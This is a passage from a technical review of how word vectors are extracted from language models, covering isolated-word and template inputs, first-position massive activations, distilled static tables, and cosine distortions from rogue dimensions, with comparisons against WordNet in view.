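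When a decoder such as GPT-2 splits a word into pieces, only the last piece's activation can reflect the whole word, because each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) therefore use only the last piece in *Contrastive Visual Semantic Pretraining Magnifies the Semantics of Natural Language Representations*. In an encoder such as BERT, any piece's activation can reflect the whole word, since tokens also draw on those that follow.

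When a tokenizer splits a word, even the last piece's vector takes several layers to incorporate the earlier pieces. In *VAST* (2022), Wolfe and Caliskan measured how much closer each word's vector was to those of pleasant words than to those of unpleasant ones, and correlated the result with people's ratings of pleasantness. The correlation was already 0.70 at the input layer for words that GPT-2 keeps whole, but peaked at 0.46, in layer 8, for words that it splits. WordNet contains many rare nouns that tokenizers split, so a layer that works for a common noun such as *tree* may be too early for a rarer one such as *sapling*.

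With some tokenizers, a space before the word also matters. Byte-pair tokenizers, which GPT-2 and many later models use, treat the space as part of the token, so *dog* at the start of a text and *dog* in the middle of a sentence are different tokens with different input vectors. BERT's tokenizer ignores the space. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) added a leading space to isolated words and compared the resulting vectors with the WS353 ratings. Three models' scores did not change, but one OpenAI model's score fell from 0.723 to 0.551 and a Qwen model's rose from 0.356 to 0.542. Capital letters can change the token too, so the *Animal* that Nava and Wyart fed to their models is usually a different token from *animal*.

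A template puts a space before the word, because the word follows other words in a sentence. Typical templates are "This is [word]" and "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The final question mark can affect the word's activation in an encoder but not in a decoder.

The template's words also influence the activation, especially in late layers. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan compared the neutral template "This is [word]" with sentences that clashed with the word, such as one calling a nasty thing very pleasant to think about. In layer 8 of GPT-2, the correlations for the two differed by no more than 0.01. In layer 11, the correlation was 0.76 for the neutral template and 0.55 for the clashing sentences. Unlike random sentences, a fixed template at least gives every word the same context.

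### The first position in a decoder

In a decoder without a start marker, an isolated word begins at the first position, where activations are unusual. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few values in a model's activations can be 100,000 times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, these values appear in two fixed coordinates at the starting token and the first period or line break. They stay almost the same whatever the input.

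Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested whether the meaning of the first token affects whether it develops massive activations. For each of seven Llama and Qwen models, they placed every vocabulary item at the first position. In each model, more than 98% of the items developed massive activations there, though they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the items that did not develop them at the first position were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

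They explain the effect as follows. In each layer's attention step, a token takes in information from itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so the step only multiplies its vector by a fixed matrix. In the early layers, this pushes almost any token's vector towards the same direction. A feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, then responds roughly to the square of the vector's component in that direction and writes huge values into a few coordinates. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the values persist until a late layer cancels them. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in layer 2 of 32 and disappear in layer 31. Later tokens also give the first token a disproportionate share of their attention, a pattern known as an attention sink.

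Researchers still disagree about parts of the mechanism. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a premise of one explanation published earlier that year holds for only a few models. The effect on the vectors is better established. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, which adds no start marker. From layer 7 onwards, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for every input they tried.

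This is very bad for cosines. Suppose that each word's vector consists of a shared part of length 1,000 and a part of its own of length 50, at right angles to the shared part. If two words' own parts are also at right angles to each other, the cosine is

1,000² / (1,000² + 50²) ≈ 0.9975

Even if the words' own parts point in opposite directions, the cosine is 0.995. Ranking word pairs by cosine could still give the same order if the shared part were exactly constant. But each word's own part turns its vector by only about 3°, so small variations in the direction of the shared part can outweigh the differences in meaning.

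Subtracting the mean over all words removes the constant part but not these variations. It also works badly if the list mixes single-token and multi-token words. If the researcher takes each word's vector from its last token, the single-token words have first-position vectors and the others do not, so the mean falls between the two groups. Averaging each word's token vectors doesn't help either, since the first token's huge values dominate the average.

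A start marker largely avoids the problem by taking the first position. The best evidence comes from Wolfe and Caliskan's comparison of GPT-2 with CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. CLIP's text component has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 and always adds markers, so they tested GPT-2 both with and without them. For isolated words, the table gives the correlation with human similarity ratings at each model's best layer.

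| Ratings | GPT-2, word alone | GPT-2, with markers | CLIP, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| WS353 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The end marker comes after the word, so it can't affect GPT-2's vector for that word, and the whole improvement must come from the start marker. Even the best layer is nearly useless without the start marker, and with it GPT-2 still scores below the 0.516 it reached on RG65 in Bommasani and colleagues' test of averaged vectors.

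CLIP's results show that isolated words are adequate input for some models. Its SimLex-999 score is slightly above the 0.442 that Bommasani and colleagues measured for word2vec, though it scores lower than word2vec on verbs. CLIP was trained to tell apart image captions, many of them short, while GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word.

### Ten models, three kinds of input

The most thorough comparison of the three extraction methods is *Where meaning lives*, by Tikhomirova and Wulff. They tested five encoders, including BERT Large and RoBERTa Large, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. For each word w, they computed three vectors at every layer. If h(w, c) is the activation of w in context c, the vectors are:

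isolated: h(w, no context)

template: h(w, "What is the meaning of the word w?")

averaged: (1/50) · [h(w, s₁) + … + h(w, s₅₀)]

The sentences s₁ to s₅₀ are a random sample from C4, a large collection of web text. If the tokenizer split a word into pieces, the word's vector is the average of the pieces' vectors.

They then tested how well each vector predicted 58 psycholinguistic features. Most of these are human norms, such as how concrete or pleasant people rate a word, how strongly they experience it through smell, or how quickly they recognize it. Others, such as word frequency, come from text. The list contained 9,966 words, about half of them nouns.

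For every feature, model, layer and extraction method, they fitted a ridge regression, which predicts the feature from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and penalizes large weights. The penalty is necessary because the vectors have up to 5,376 coordinates, while they trained each regression on only about 3,200 words. They measured success by R² on words held back from training. An R² of 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

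A regression on so many coordinates can find patterns that have nothing to do with the feature. As a control, the researchers shuffled the feature values among the words and fitted the regressions again. They define selectivity as the difference:

selectivity = R²(true values) − R²(shuffled values)

The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so selectivity is always higher than the true R². For example, a regression with an R² of 0.40 on the true values and −0.20 on the shuffled ones has a selectivity of 0.60. A method could therefore gain selectivity by doing worse on shuffled values, so it is important to check the true R² as well.

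Vectors from either kind of context outperformed isolated-word vectors. Context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and helped on all 58 features. Plain R² rose by 0.106, so the subtraction accounts for little of the gain. Averaged vectors also consistently outperformed template vectors, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies running 50 sentences per word. They consider the template an efficient alternative for large studies.

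The final layer never had the highest selectivity for any combination of feature and model. In decoders, the best layer was in the last fifth of the network in fewer than 1% of cases, whether measured by selectivity or plain R². In encoders, it was there in 7% of cases by selectivity but 30% by plain R². Isolated words produced sharper and later peaks, while vectors from contexts kept 80–90% of their best selectivity across much of the network. A study that uses only isolated words could therefore place a type of information in a narrow band of layers when it is accessible in almost all of them.

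The first-position effect may partly explain why isolated words did worse in decoders. The effect occurs for 99.93% of the vocabulary of Qwen3-14B, a smaller relative of one of the decoders. But isolated words also did worse in the encoders, where the first token can take in information from the rest of the input, so the lack of context must matter too.

These results may not carry over to a taxonomy, because the targets are features of single words, while path distance is a relation between two. An extraction method may make concreteness easier to predict without moving *owl* closer to *bird*. Ridge regression can also give almost no weight to an uninformative coordinate, whereas cosine similarity uses every coordinate without reweighting it. If massive activations are present, isolated words could be at a greater disadvantage in a cosine comparison than in this experiment.

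Isolated words may also work better for measuring some properties than others. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared a language model's vectors for isolated words with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation reached 0.71 for valence (how pleasant a word is) but only 0.23 for arousal (how intense an emotion it evokes). The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word doesn't provide. This is plausible, but arousal might be hard to measure even from words in sentences.

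### Isolated vectors against word2vec and GloVe

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, asked whether isolated-word vectors from large language models improve on older ones. They tested seven models they class as large and six smaller ones, including word2vec, GloVe and SBERT, an encoder trained to produce sentence vectors. They took about 80,000 words from WordNet, fed in each word alone, and averaged its token vectors at the final layer. Word2vec and GloVe had vectors for only about 50,000 and 60,000 of the words, respectively.

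The first comparison used the cosine similarity between pairs of words. Random pairs had higher cosines in most of the large models than in the static embeddings. This is a problem only if related pairs don't have even higher cosines, and in many of the models the two groups overlapped heavily. Word2vec, GloVe, SBERT and Google's PaLM embedding model separated related from unrelated pairs best.

The second test used analogies from a collection called BATS. To solve "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", a program computes

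v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

and looks for the word with the nearest vector. The answer counts as correct only if that word is the expected one, here *queen*. The table gives the share of correct answers for this method and for LRCos, an alternative that also trains a classifier to recognize words of the right kind.

| Model | Vector addition | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
| ADA-002 (OpenAI) | 0.412 | 0.375 |
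| PaLM embedding model (Google) | 0.398 | 0.534 |
| GloVe | 0.348 | 0.488 |
| word2vec | 0.323 | 0.461 |
| SBERT | 0.243 | 0.487 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.145 | 0.131 |
| OLMo | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| Mistral | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| SimCSE | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| OpenELM | 0.017 | 0.014 |

Mahajan and colleagues conclude in their summary that large language models do better on analogies, but their table supports this for only two of the seven large models. Those two are commercial models built to produce embeddings. The other five, which did worse than word2vec and GloVe, are general text generators. But training for embeddings does not guarantee good results, since SimCSE, an encoder trained to produce sentence vectors, came second to last.

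This result counts against the isolated-word method, but not necessarily against the large models. The researchers used only the final layer, which was never the best in Tikhomirova and Wulff's experiment, and averaged the pieces of each word, which suits encoders better than decoders. Word2vec and GloVe probably also had an advantage because they lacked vectors for many of the words and so had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The analogies mix changes of word form with relations of meaning, so an overall score is weak evidence about is-a links.

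The same paper contains more direct evidence that isolated-word vectors are unusual. The researchers had another language model write sentences for each of 1,200 words and measured the angles between final-layer vectors. When a word appeared in several paraphrases of one sentence, its LLaMA2 vectors were on average 41° apart. If these vectors scatter independently around a middle, an isolated vector at that middle would be about 30° from each, but the measured angle was 73°. When the sentences used the word in different senses, its vectors were 60° apart, and the isolated vector was 88° from them.

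Mahajan and colleagues see the large angle between a word's isolated vector and its vectors in context as a strength of LLaMA2, a sign of sensitivity to context. It is a drawback for someone who wants one vector to represent a word's uses, because the isolated vector lies well outside the range of those uses. The gap was smaller in SBERT, where paraphrases were 26° apart and the isolated vector was 45° from them.

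### Short prompts for text-embedding models

Ranjan studied text-embedding models, which are built for tasks such as search. These models return one vector for the whole input, so the vector for "meaning: dog" represents the prompt as well as the word. It can still serve as a word-level vector, although it is not a contextual activation of *dog*.

He tested seven such models with eight input formats. Four used the bare word with or without spaces around it, and four put a short phrase in front of it. He then compared the cosines with human ratings in three collections: SimLex-999, WS353 and MEN, which has 3,000 pairs rated for relatedness. These are the correlations on SimLex-999 for five of the formats:

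| Model | Word alone | Leading space | "word:" | "meaning:" | "Represent the semantic concept:" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.692 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.641 | 0.619 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.566 | 0.486 | 0.547 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.510 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.502 | 0.523 | 0.597 | 0.671 | 0.612 |
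| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.286 | 0.495 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.567 |
| voyage-3 | −0.071 | 0.086 | 0.426 | 0.457 | 0.587 |

With the best format, every model improved on every collection. The highest scores were 0.692 on SimLex-999, 0.811 on WS353 and 0.855 on MEN. The largest change was in voyage-3, which was useless with bare words on all three collections but reached 0.587, 0.715 and 0.826 when instructed to represent the semantic concept.

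These gains are somewhat overstated, because Ranjan chose the best format for each model using the same ratings that produced the scores. A researcher who has to pick one format in advance would do well with "meaning:" or "word:", each of which beat the bare word in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and collection. The longer instruction gave the highest score on each collection, but it was riskier. It beat the bare word in only 15 of the 21 combinations and lowered all-mpnet-base-v2's score on WS353 from 0.744 to 0.651.

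Ranjan mainly attributes the benefit to semantic priming, in which the phrase signals to the model that the input is a word whose meaning matters. His results suggest that priming is only part of the explanation. Putting a space, which carries no meaning, on each side of the word raised voyage-3's score on SimLex-999 from −0.071 to 0.391. Qwen3-Embedding-8B also did best on WS353 and MEN with spaces rather than phrases. Some of the benefit must come from different tokens or a longer input.

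Even with bare words, five of the seven models scored at least 0.502 on SimLex-999, above the 0.48 that Ranjan cites for LexVec, the best static method in his comparison. On MEN, the same five scored between 0.738 and 0.784, close to the 0.74 he gives for word2vec and GloVe but below the 0.81 for FastText. The advantage over static embeddings is clearer for similarity than for relatedness, which is encouraging for comparisons with is-a distances. But the developers of the commercial models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes synonym lists or dictionary definitions.

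### When one pass per word is enough

The main argument for isolated words and templates is that they take less computation. For the 9,966 words in Tikhomirova and Wulff's list, either method needs 9,966 short inputs, while averaging over 50 contexts per word needs 498,300 sentences. With very large vocabularies or models, this difference may determine which method to use.

Single-pass methods are also easier to reproduce. Two researchers with the same model and word list will get practically the same vectors if they agree on the markers, spaces, capitals, layer and token. With averaging, they also need the same sentences. Single-pass methods avoid bias from a second corpus, although the model's training text still influences the vectors.

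A word alone is an unnatural input for a model trained on running text, and in some decoders, putting the word in the first position can ruin its vector. A template moves the word out of the first position with almost no extra computation, so there is little reason to prefer isolated words in a decoder without a start marker. The case for a template is weaker but still good in an encoder or a text-embedding model.

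Neither method solves the problem of word senses. The prompt "What is the meaning of the word crane?" doesn't specify the bird or the machine, so the vector may reflect whichever sense was more common in the training text. With averaging, a researcher can at least examine the sentences and remove those that use the wrong sense.

A template that differs from word to word could pick out a sense, for example by adding a short definition. But a definition often names the hypernym, as in "crane, a large bird". The vectors for *crane* and *owl* might then be close because both inputs contain *bird*, and the comparison with WordNet would partly measure text the researcher supplied.

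## Distilling a static table from a contextual model: training experiments

Distillation trains new word vectors, whereas averaging and prompting read out vectors that a model already computes. The researcher creates a table with one vector per word, runs a contextual model (the teacher) over a body of text, and adjusts the table to fit a target computed from the teacher's output. The finished vectors depend on the teacher, the text, and the loss (the formula that scores how far the table is from its target), so any of the three could explain a good match with WordNet.

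### Predicting a word from the teacher's sentence vector

Gupta and Jaggi introduced an early method of this kind, X2Static, in *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models*. It adapts CBOW, a form of word2vec that predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. A later variant of CBOW, Sent2Vec, averages over the rest of the sentence instead of a small window. X2Static replaces that average of static vectors with an average of the teacher's activations:

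sentence version: c(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ M(S, w)

paragraph version: c(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ M(P, w)

Both sums run over the words w of sentence S, which has |S| words. M(S, w) is the teacher's last-layer activation for w when the input is S, and P is the paragraph containing S. The paragraph version needs only one pass per paragraph, and its activations can carry information from nearby sentences.

Training then adjusts the static vectors u so that c predicts which words the sentence contains. For a target word t and a set N of words drawn at random (negative samples), the loss is

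L = ℓ(u_t · c) + Σ ℓ(−u_n · c), summed over n in N, where ℓ(x) = log(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose c comes from a sentence about an owl hunting at dusk. If u for *owl* has an inner product of 2 with c, it adds 0.13 to the loss. A random word such as *tractor* adds 0.31 if its inner product is −1, but 1.31 if it is 1. Training moves the vector for *owl* towards c and the vector for *tractor* away from it, while the teacher stays fixed.

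Gupta and Jaggi leave the target word in the sentence when computing c, so its own activation makes up 1/|S| of c. Masking the word first would be cleaner, but the teacher would then have to process each sentence once for every word in it.

X2Static is still a co-occurrence method. With k negative samples drawn from a distribution Q, the loss is lowest when

u_t · c = log [ P(t | c) / (k · Q(t)) ]

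If Q(t) is the word's frequency, this is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the sentence vector, minus the constant log k. The table records which words occur in which kinds of sentence, and the teacher's activations determine which sentences count as similar.

### How much of the score comes from the teacher

Gupta and Jaggi trained their tables on an English Wikipedia corpus of 54 million sentences and 1.28 billion words, with the same untuned settings for every teacher. For comparison, they averaged activations over the same corpus and trained skip-gram, CBOW and Sent2Vec on it. They tuned the last three extensively, choosing the settings with the best mean score on the test collections. These included a fifth collection of 2,034 pairs containing rare words.

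The table gives the correlation (ρ) with human ratings for vectors derived from 12-layer teachers. The averaged vectors come from the layer with the best mean score, and the distilled vectors come from the paragraph version.

| Vectors | RG65 | WS353 | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | Rare words | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.826 | 0.714 | 0.406 | 0.272 | 0.485 | 0.541 |
| CBOW | 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.410 | 0.263 | 0.404 | 0.482 |
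| Sent2Vec | 0.781 | 0.741 | 0.503 | 0.330 | 0.425 | 0.556 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.695 | 0.677 | 0.520 | 0.389 | 0.434 | 0.543 |
| BERT, distilled | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.538 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.603 |
| RoBERTa, averaged | 0.673 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.442 | 0.466 | 0.560 |
| RoBERTa, distilled | 0.806 | 0.764 | 0.554 | 0.472 | 0.550 | 0.629 |
| GPT-2, averaged | 0.683 | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.391 | 0.456 | 0.537 |
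| GPT-2, distilled | 0.788 | 0.727 | 0.542 | 0.473 | 0.567 | 0.619 |

Distillation beat averaging for every teacher on every collection. But Sent2Vec, trained on the same corpus with a similar loss and no teacher, already has much of the same advantage over skip-gram. On SimLex-999, it scores 0.097 above skip-gram, and using BERT as the teacher adds only another 0.035. The teacher matters more for verbs and rare words, where BERT adds about 0.10 to Sent2Vec's score.

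RG65 is the most relevant collection for a noun taxonomy because it contains only nouns. On this collection, the three teachers changed Sent2Vec's score by between −0.03 and 0.02, and CBOW scored higher than every distilled table, even those from 24-layer teachers. The ranking is uncertain with only 65 pairs, but it provides no evidence that static vectors need a teacher to capture noun similarity.

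Sent2Vec is an imperfect control because it leaves the target word out of the context, trains its own context vectors and can add vectors for short phrases. It also benefited from tuning on the test collections, so the comparison may understate how much the teachers contribute.

Averaged vectors from the 24-layer teachers had mean scores of 0.578 for BERT, 0.568 for RoBERTa and 0.516 for GPT-2, but the tables distilled from these teachers all scored between 0.627 and 0.628. The three models may contain equally good information about words, with raw cosines capturing less of it for GPT-2. Or the tables may score alike because they were trained on the same corpus with the same loss. Gupta and Jaggi propose using distilled vectors to measure how much a contextual model encodes about words, but the second explanation would make that measure rather insensitive.

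Unlike the averaged vectors' scores, the distilled vectors' scores kept rising as the corpus grew or were already well ahead. This may be because training can keep adding information to the table about which words occur where. But a larger corpus also means more training steps, so it is again unclear whether the extra text or the extra training helped.

### Sentence encoders as teachers

More recent methods first extract a static table and then train it, which makes it easier to see what each step adds. They are designed for fast sentence processing, so they represent a sentence as the average of its words' static vectors. The teacher models are sentence encoders like SBERT.

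Wada, Hirakawa and colleagues (2025), in *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation*, used the encoder GTE-base and a list of 150,000 words. They began with plain context averaging over 100 sentences per word. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the average vectors of 100,000 sentences, rather than to the word vectors as others usually do, so that the result reflects differences between sentences. They discarded the seven strongest directions, because earlier work had found that this can improve word vectors, and kept the next 256.

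Only then did they train the table. Within a batch of 128 sentences, they converted the cosines s between sentence i and the others into shares:

p(i, j) = exp(s_ij / 0.05) / Σ exp(s_ik / 0.05), summed over k ≠ i

The loss pushes the shares computed from the static table toward the teacher's. Dividing the cosines by 0.05 puts most of the weight on the closest sentences. If the teacher's cosines for two candidates are 0.8 and 0.6, the first candidate's share is e⁴, or about 55, times the second's.

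The mean scores on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 text datasets, were:

| Steps applied | MTEB mean |
|---|---|
| Averaging over 100 sentences | 44.2 |
| Averaging and distillation, no PCA | 44.4 |
| Averaging and PCA on word vectors | 48.1 |
| Averaging and PCA on sentences, strongest directions kept | 48.8 |
| Averaging and PCA on sentences, seven strongest removed | 49.9 |
| All steps, including distillation | 52.0 |

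PCA contributed 5.7 of the 7.8 points gained, and distillation hardly helped without it. For bilingual tables, Wada and colleagues replaced distillation with contrastive training, which moves a sentence's vector towards that of its translation and away from those of other sentences. PCA raised the score for finding English–Japanese translations from 28.6 to 74.6, and contrastive training then raised it to 79.0.

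The strongest direction in the English table was related to style. Its values correlated at −0.63 with people's ratings of how formal 960 emails were. Words in one synset, such as *car* and *automobile*, can differ in formality, so removing such a direction could improve a taxonomy comparison too, but Wada and colleagues tested only sentence and document tasks.

Model2Vec, from the open-source developer Minish, starts from isolated-word input instead. According to Minish's *Model2Vec* documentation, the software passes each vocabulary token through the encoder alone, applies PCA to the table, and multiplies each vector by a weight that depends on the token's probability p:

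weight = 0.001 / (0.001 + p)

An optional training step, Tokenlearn, then adjusts the token vectors so that their average over a text approximates the encoder's vector for that text. Minish's *POTION* (2024) describes the first version, which was trained on about a million texts. Training raised the overall average score from 46.79 to 50.54, but the word-similarity score only from 49.18 to 50.75. GloVe scored 43.05 on word similarity.

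Two earlier Minish tables without this training scored higher on word similarity (54.29 and 57.99) than the trained one. They appear from their names to use GloVe's word list. That would explain their advantage, because a token table can represent a word that is split into pieces, such as *sapling*, only by averaging the pieces' vectors. The choice of vocabulary could therefore affect a taxonomy comparison more than training does. Better read-out also helped sentence tasks. In Minish's *New improvements to model2vec distillation* (2025), changes to pooling, weighting and normalization raised the overall average from 46.79 to 48.59 without any training.

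### Why sentence scores say little about word distances

Some of these improvements cannot affect a comparison with WordNet. The frequency weight multiplies a word's whole vector by one number, about 0.02 for a word that makes up 5% of the text and almost 1 for a rare noun. This changes the word's influence on a sentence average but not its angle to any other word. Wada and colleagues found that PCA and distillation similarly shortened the vectors of articles, prepositions and numerals relative to those of nouns. This part of the gain therefore also disappears in a taxonomy comparison.

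Vectors that carry no meaning can also score well on sentence tasks. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) gave every token a random vector and applied the usual kind of post-processing. On sentence similarity, the results came close to those of vectors derived from BERT. Two sentences that share words have similar averages even if the word vectors are random, but random vectors are no more likely to place *owl* near *bird* than near *poppy*.

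### What the corpus does to nouns without any teacher

The training text and the definition of context affect how well nouns fit WordNet, even without a teacher model. In *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained skip-gram tables on nine versions of English Wikipedia, with a window of either one or five words on each side. In the main table, each word had a separate vector for each part of speech it was used as.

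They assigned each of 4,927 frequent nouns to one of 26 broad WordNet categories, using its first synset, and measured what share of its ten nearest nouns were in the same category. The share was 0.477 with the narrow window and 0.426 with the wide one. The wide window matched relatedness ratings better, with ρ at 0.748 against 0.730 for the narrow window on the nouns in MEN at 100 dimensions. Changing only the window, with the same corpus and loss, can therefore change how well the vectors fit WordNet's categories.

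This suggests that X2Static, which uses a whole sentence as context, might put associated words too close together for comparison with a taxonomy. But Sent2Vec also uses whole sentences and still beat skip-gram on SimLex-999, so other details of training must matter too.

Giving nouns their own vectors, separate from verb uses of the same spelling, changed scores on the SimLex-999 nouns by at most 0.007. Adding adjectives to a corpus of nouns helped only slightly more than adding random words, with gains of 0.002 to 0.012. Mixing word classes therefore seems a minor problem for a trained table of nouns, though it may matter for activations from late layers.

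Reducing the number of dimensions affected similarity scores more than agreement with WordNet. With the narrow window, using PCA over all words to go from 300 dimensions to 100 lowered ρ on the SimLex-999 nouns from 0.469 to 0.374, but lowered the share of neighbours in the right WordNet category only from 0.477 to 0.461. Fitting PCA to common nouns separately from other words gave 0.431 and 0.484. Xue and colleagues attribute most of the difference in ρ to their weighting of words by frequency, not to the separate treatment of nouns. The methods of Wada and colleagues and of Minish also reduce dimensions, so a lower similarity score for either would not necessarily mean a worse fit with WordNet.

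### What a match with WordNet would show about the teacher

None of these experiments measured path distance. Even if a distilled table matched WordNet better than averaged activations did, that would be weak evidence about distances in the teacher model. Co-occurrence alone can produce a taxonomy-like arrangement, so the improvement might come from the training text.

Gupta and Jaggi write that distilled vectors remain compatible with the teacher. X2Static vectors are compatible in the sense that their inner products with the teacher's sentence vectors predict words. But a taxonomy comparison uses the angles between the static vectors themselves, which can differ greatly from the teacher's.

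If the teacher stretched one coordinate tenfold, a fully trained table would shrink that coordinate tenfold, because this keeps every inner product u · c, and therefore the loss, the same. Two words with averaged activations of (10, 1) and (10, −1) nearly coincide in the teacher, with a cosine of 0.98. If their distilled vectors would have been (1, 1) and (1, −1) without the stretching, they become (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98. Compatibility therefore doesn't guarantee similar distances, although real training may stop well short of this reversal.

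The objection has less force against Tokenlearn. With a mean squared error loss, and leaving aside regularization and early stopping, fitting the table is a linear regression:

E = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀT

E is the table, each row of X lists the share of each token in one text, and T contains the teacher's vectors for the texts. XᵀX records which tokens occur together. But if the teacher's text vectors were exact averages of fixed word vectors, the regression would recover those word vectors from any sufficiently varied corpus, regardless of which words occurred together. The corpus therefore affects the table only through the part of the teacher's vectors that such averages can't reproduce. For example, if the vectors for texts containing both *strawberry* and *cream* share a component that is absent when either word appears without the other, the regression divides that component between the two word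 vectors and may make them more similar.

Separating the teacher's contribution from the corpus's requires a control table trained with the same loss, text, vocabulary, number of dimensions and amount of tuning, but without the teacher. For X2Static, c could come from trainable static vectors, as it nearly does in Sent2Vec, or from a network with the teacher's architecture and random weights. In an invented example, averaged activations correlate with path distance at 0.30, the distilled table at 0.42 and the control at 0.40. We could then learn almost nothing about the teacher from the distilled table. If the control were at 0.30 instead, the teacher must have supplied something useful. Even then, the result would concern information that training can extract from the teacher, and measuring distances between the teacher's own activations would still require a read-out.

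Sentence-matching methods need a different control because their training target comes from the teacher. Malashenko, Jarsky and colleagues (2026) came close to such a control for Russian in *StaRSE*. They trained static tables to give neighbouring sentences in a document similar vectors. These tables scored 48.2 on a Russian version of MTEB, or 49.9 with filtered pairs and additional data, while two tables distilled by a version of Wada and colleagues' method scored 42.0 and 44.2. Malashenko and colleagues caution that these were single runs with different amounts of training. Their own tables also started from the input vectors of a Russian BERT model, so they still drew on a pretrained model.

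## How anisotropy and rogue dimensions distort cosine distances

Researchers usually use cosine similarity to compare the vectors that averaging, prompting and distillation produce. In many language models, almost every pair of words has a high cosine similarity, and one or two coordinates out of hundreds can determine which pairs score highest. A poor correlation with WordNet may then reflect those few coordinates more than how the model represents words. Several simple corrections can reduce these distortions, but they can also remove differences between words that reflect the taxonomy.

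### A cosine as a sum over coordinates

Ethayarajh measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different contexts. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, this average would be 0. The closer it is to 1, the narrower the cone that contains the vectors.

To find out which coordinates produce a high average, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term per coordinate:

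cos(u, v) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_d, where cᵢ = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Coordinate i's contribution to the anisotropy is the average of cᵢ over many random pairs, and the contributions of all coordinates add up to the total. If all 768 coordinates of a BERT vector contributed equally, each would supply about 0.13%. A few coordinates supply far more than that, and Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions. Rogue dimensions have means far from zero and unusually high variance, which affect a comparison with a taxonomy in different ways.

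### Large means and large variances

Suppose three words have the vectors *dog* = (1, 0), *cat* = (0.8, 0.6) and *oak* = (0, 1), and each vector then gains a third coordinate.

| Third coordinate of dog, cat, oak | dog–cat | cat–oak | dog–oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| 10, 2, 10 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.990 |
| 10, 2, 10 after standardization: 0, −2, 0 | 0.358 | 0.268 | 0.000 |

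A value of 10 for all three words pushes every cosine close to 1 but leaves their order unchanged, so Spearman's ρ with path distance would stay the same. The order survives exactly because the three original vectors have the same length. More generally, let a and b be the parts of two vectors that differ between words, and let L be the length of a large shared offset at right angles to both. Then

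cos ≈ 1 − ‖a − b‖² / (2L²)

With a large offset, the cosine therefore ranks pairs by the straight-line distance between a and b, which depends on their lengths as well as their directions.

Third-coordinate values of 10, 2 and 10 distort the distances more. They put *dog* closer to *oak* than to *cat*, because the variation in that coordinate outweighs the differences in the first two. If the third coordinate has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 across the vocabulary, standardizing it restores the original order.

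The mean and standard deviation need to come from a large sample. Standardizing with values computed from these three words alone (7.3 and 3.8) gives *dog*–*oak* a cosine of 0.33 and *dog*–*cat* a cosine of −0.09, which still wrongly places *dog* closer to *oak* than to *cat*.

### Single coordinates in BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all released in 2018 or 2019, with word2vec and GloVe for comparison. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through each model and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens. They then removed the coordinate that contributed most to the average cosine and recomputed all the cosines. The last column of the table gives r², the squared correlation between the cosines before and after the removal.

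| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from the top coordinate | r² after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 0.612 | 31.9% | 0.990 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.308 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 |

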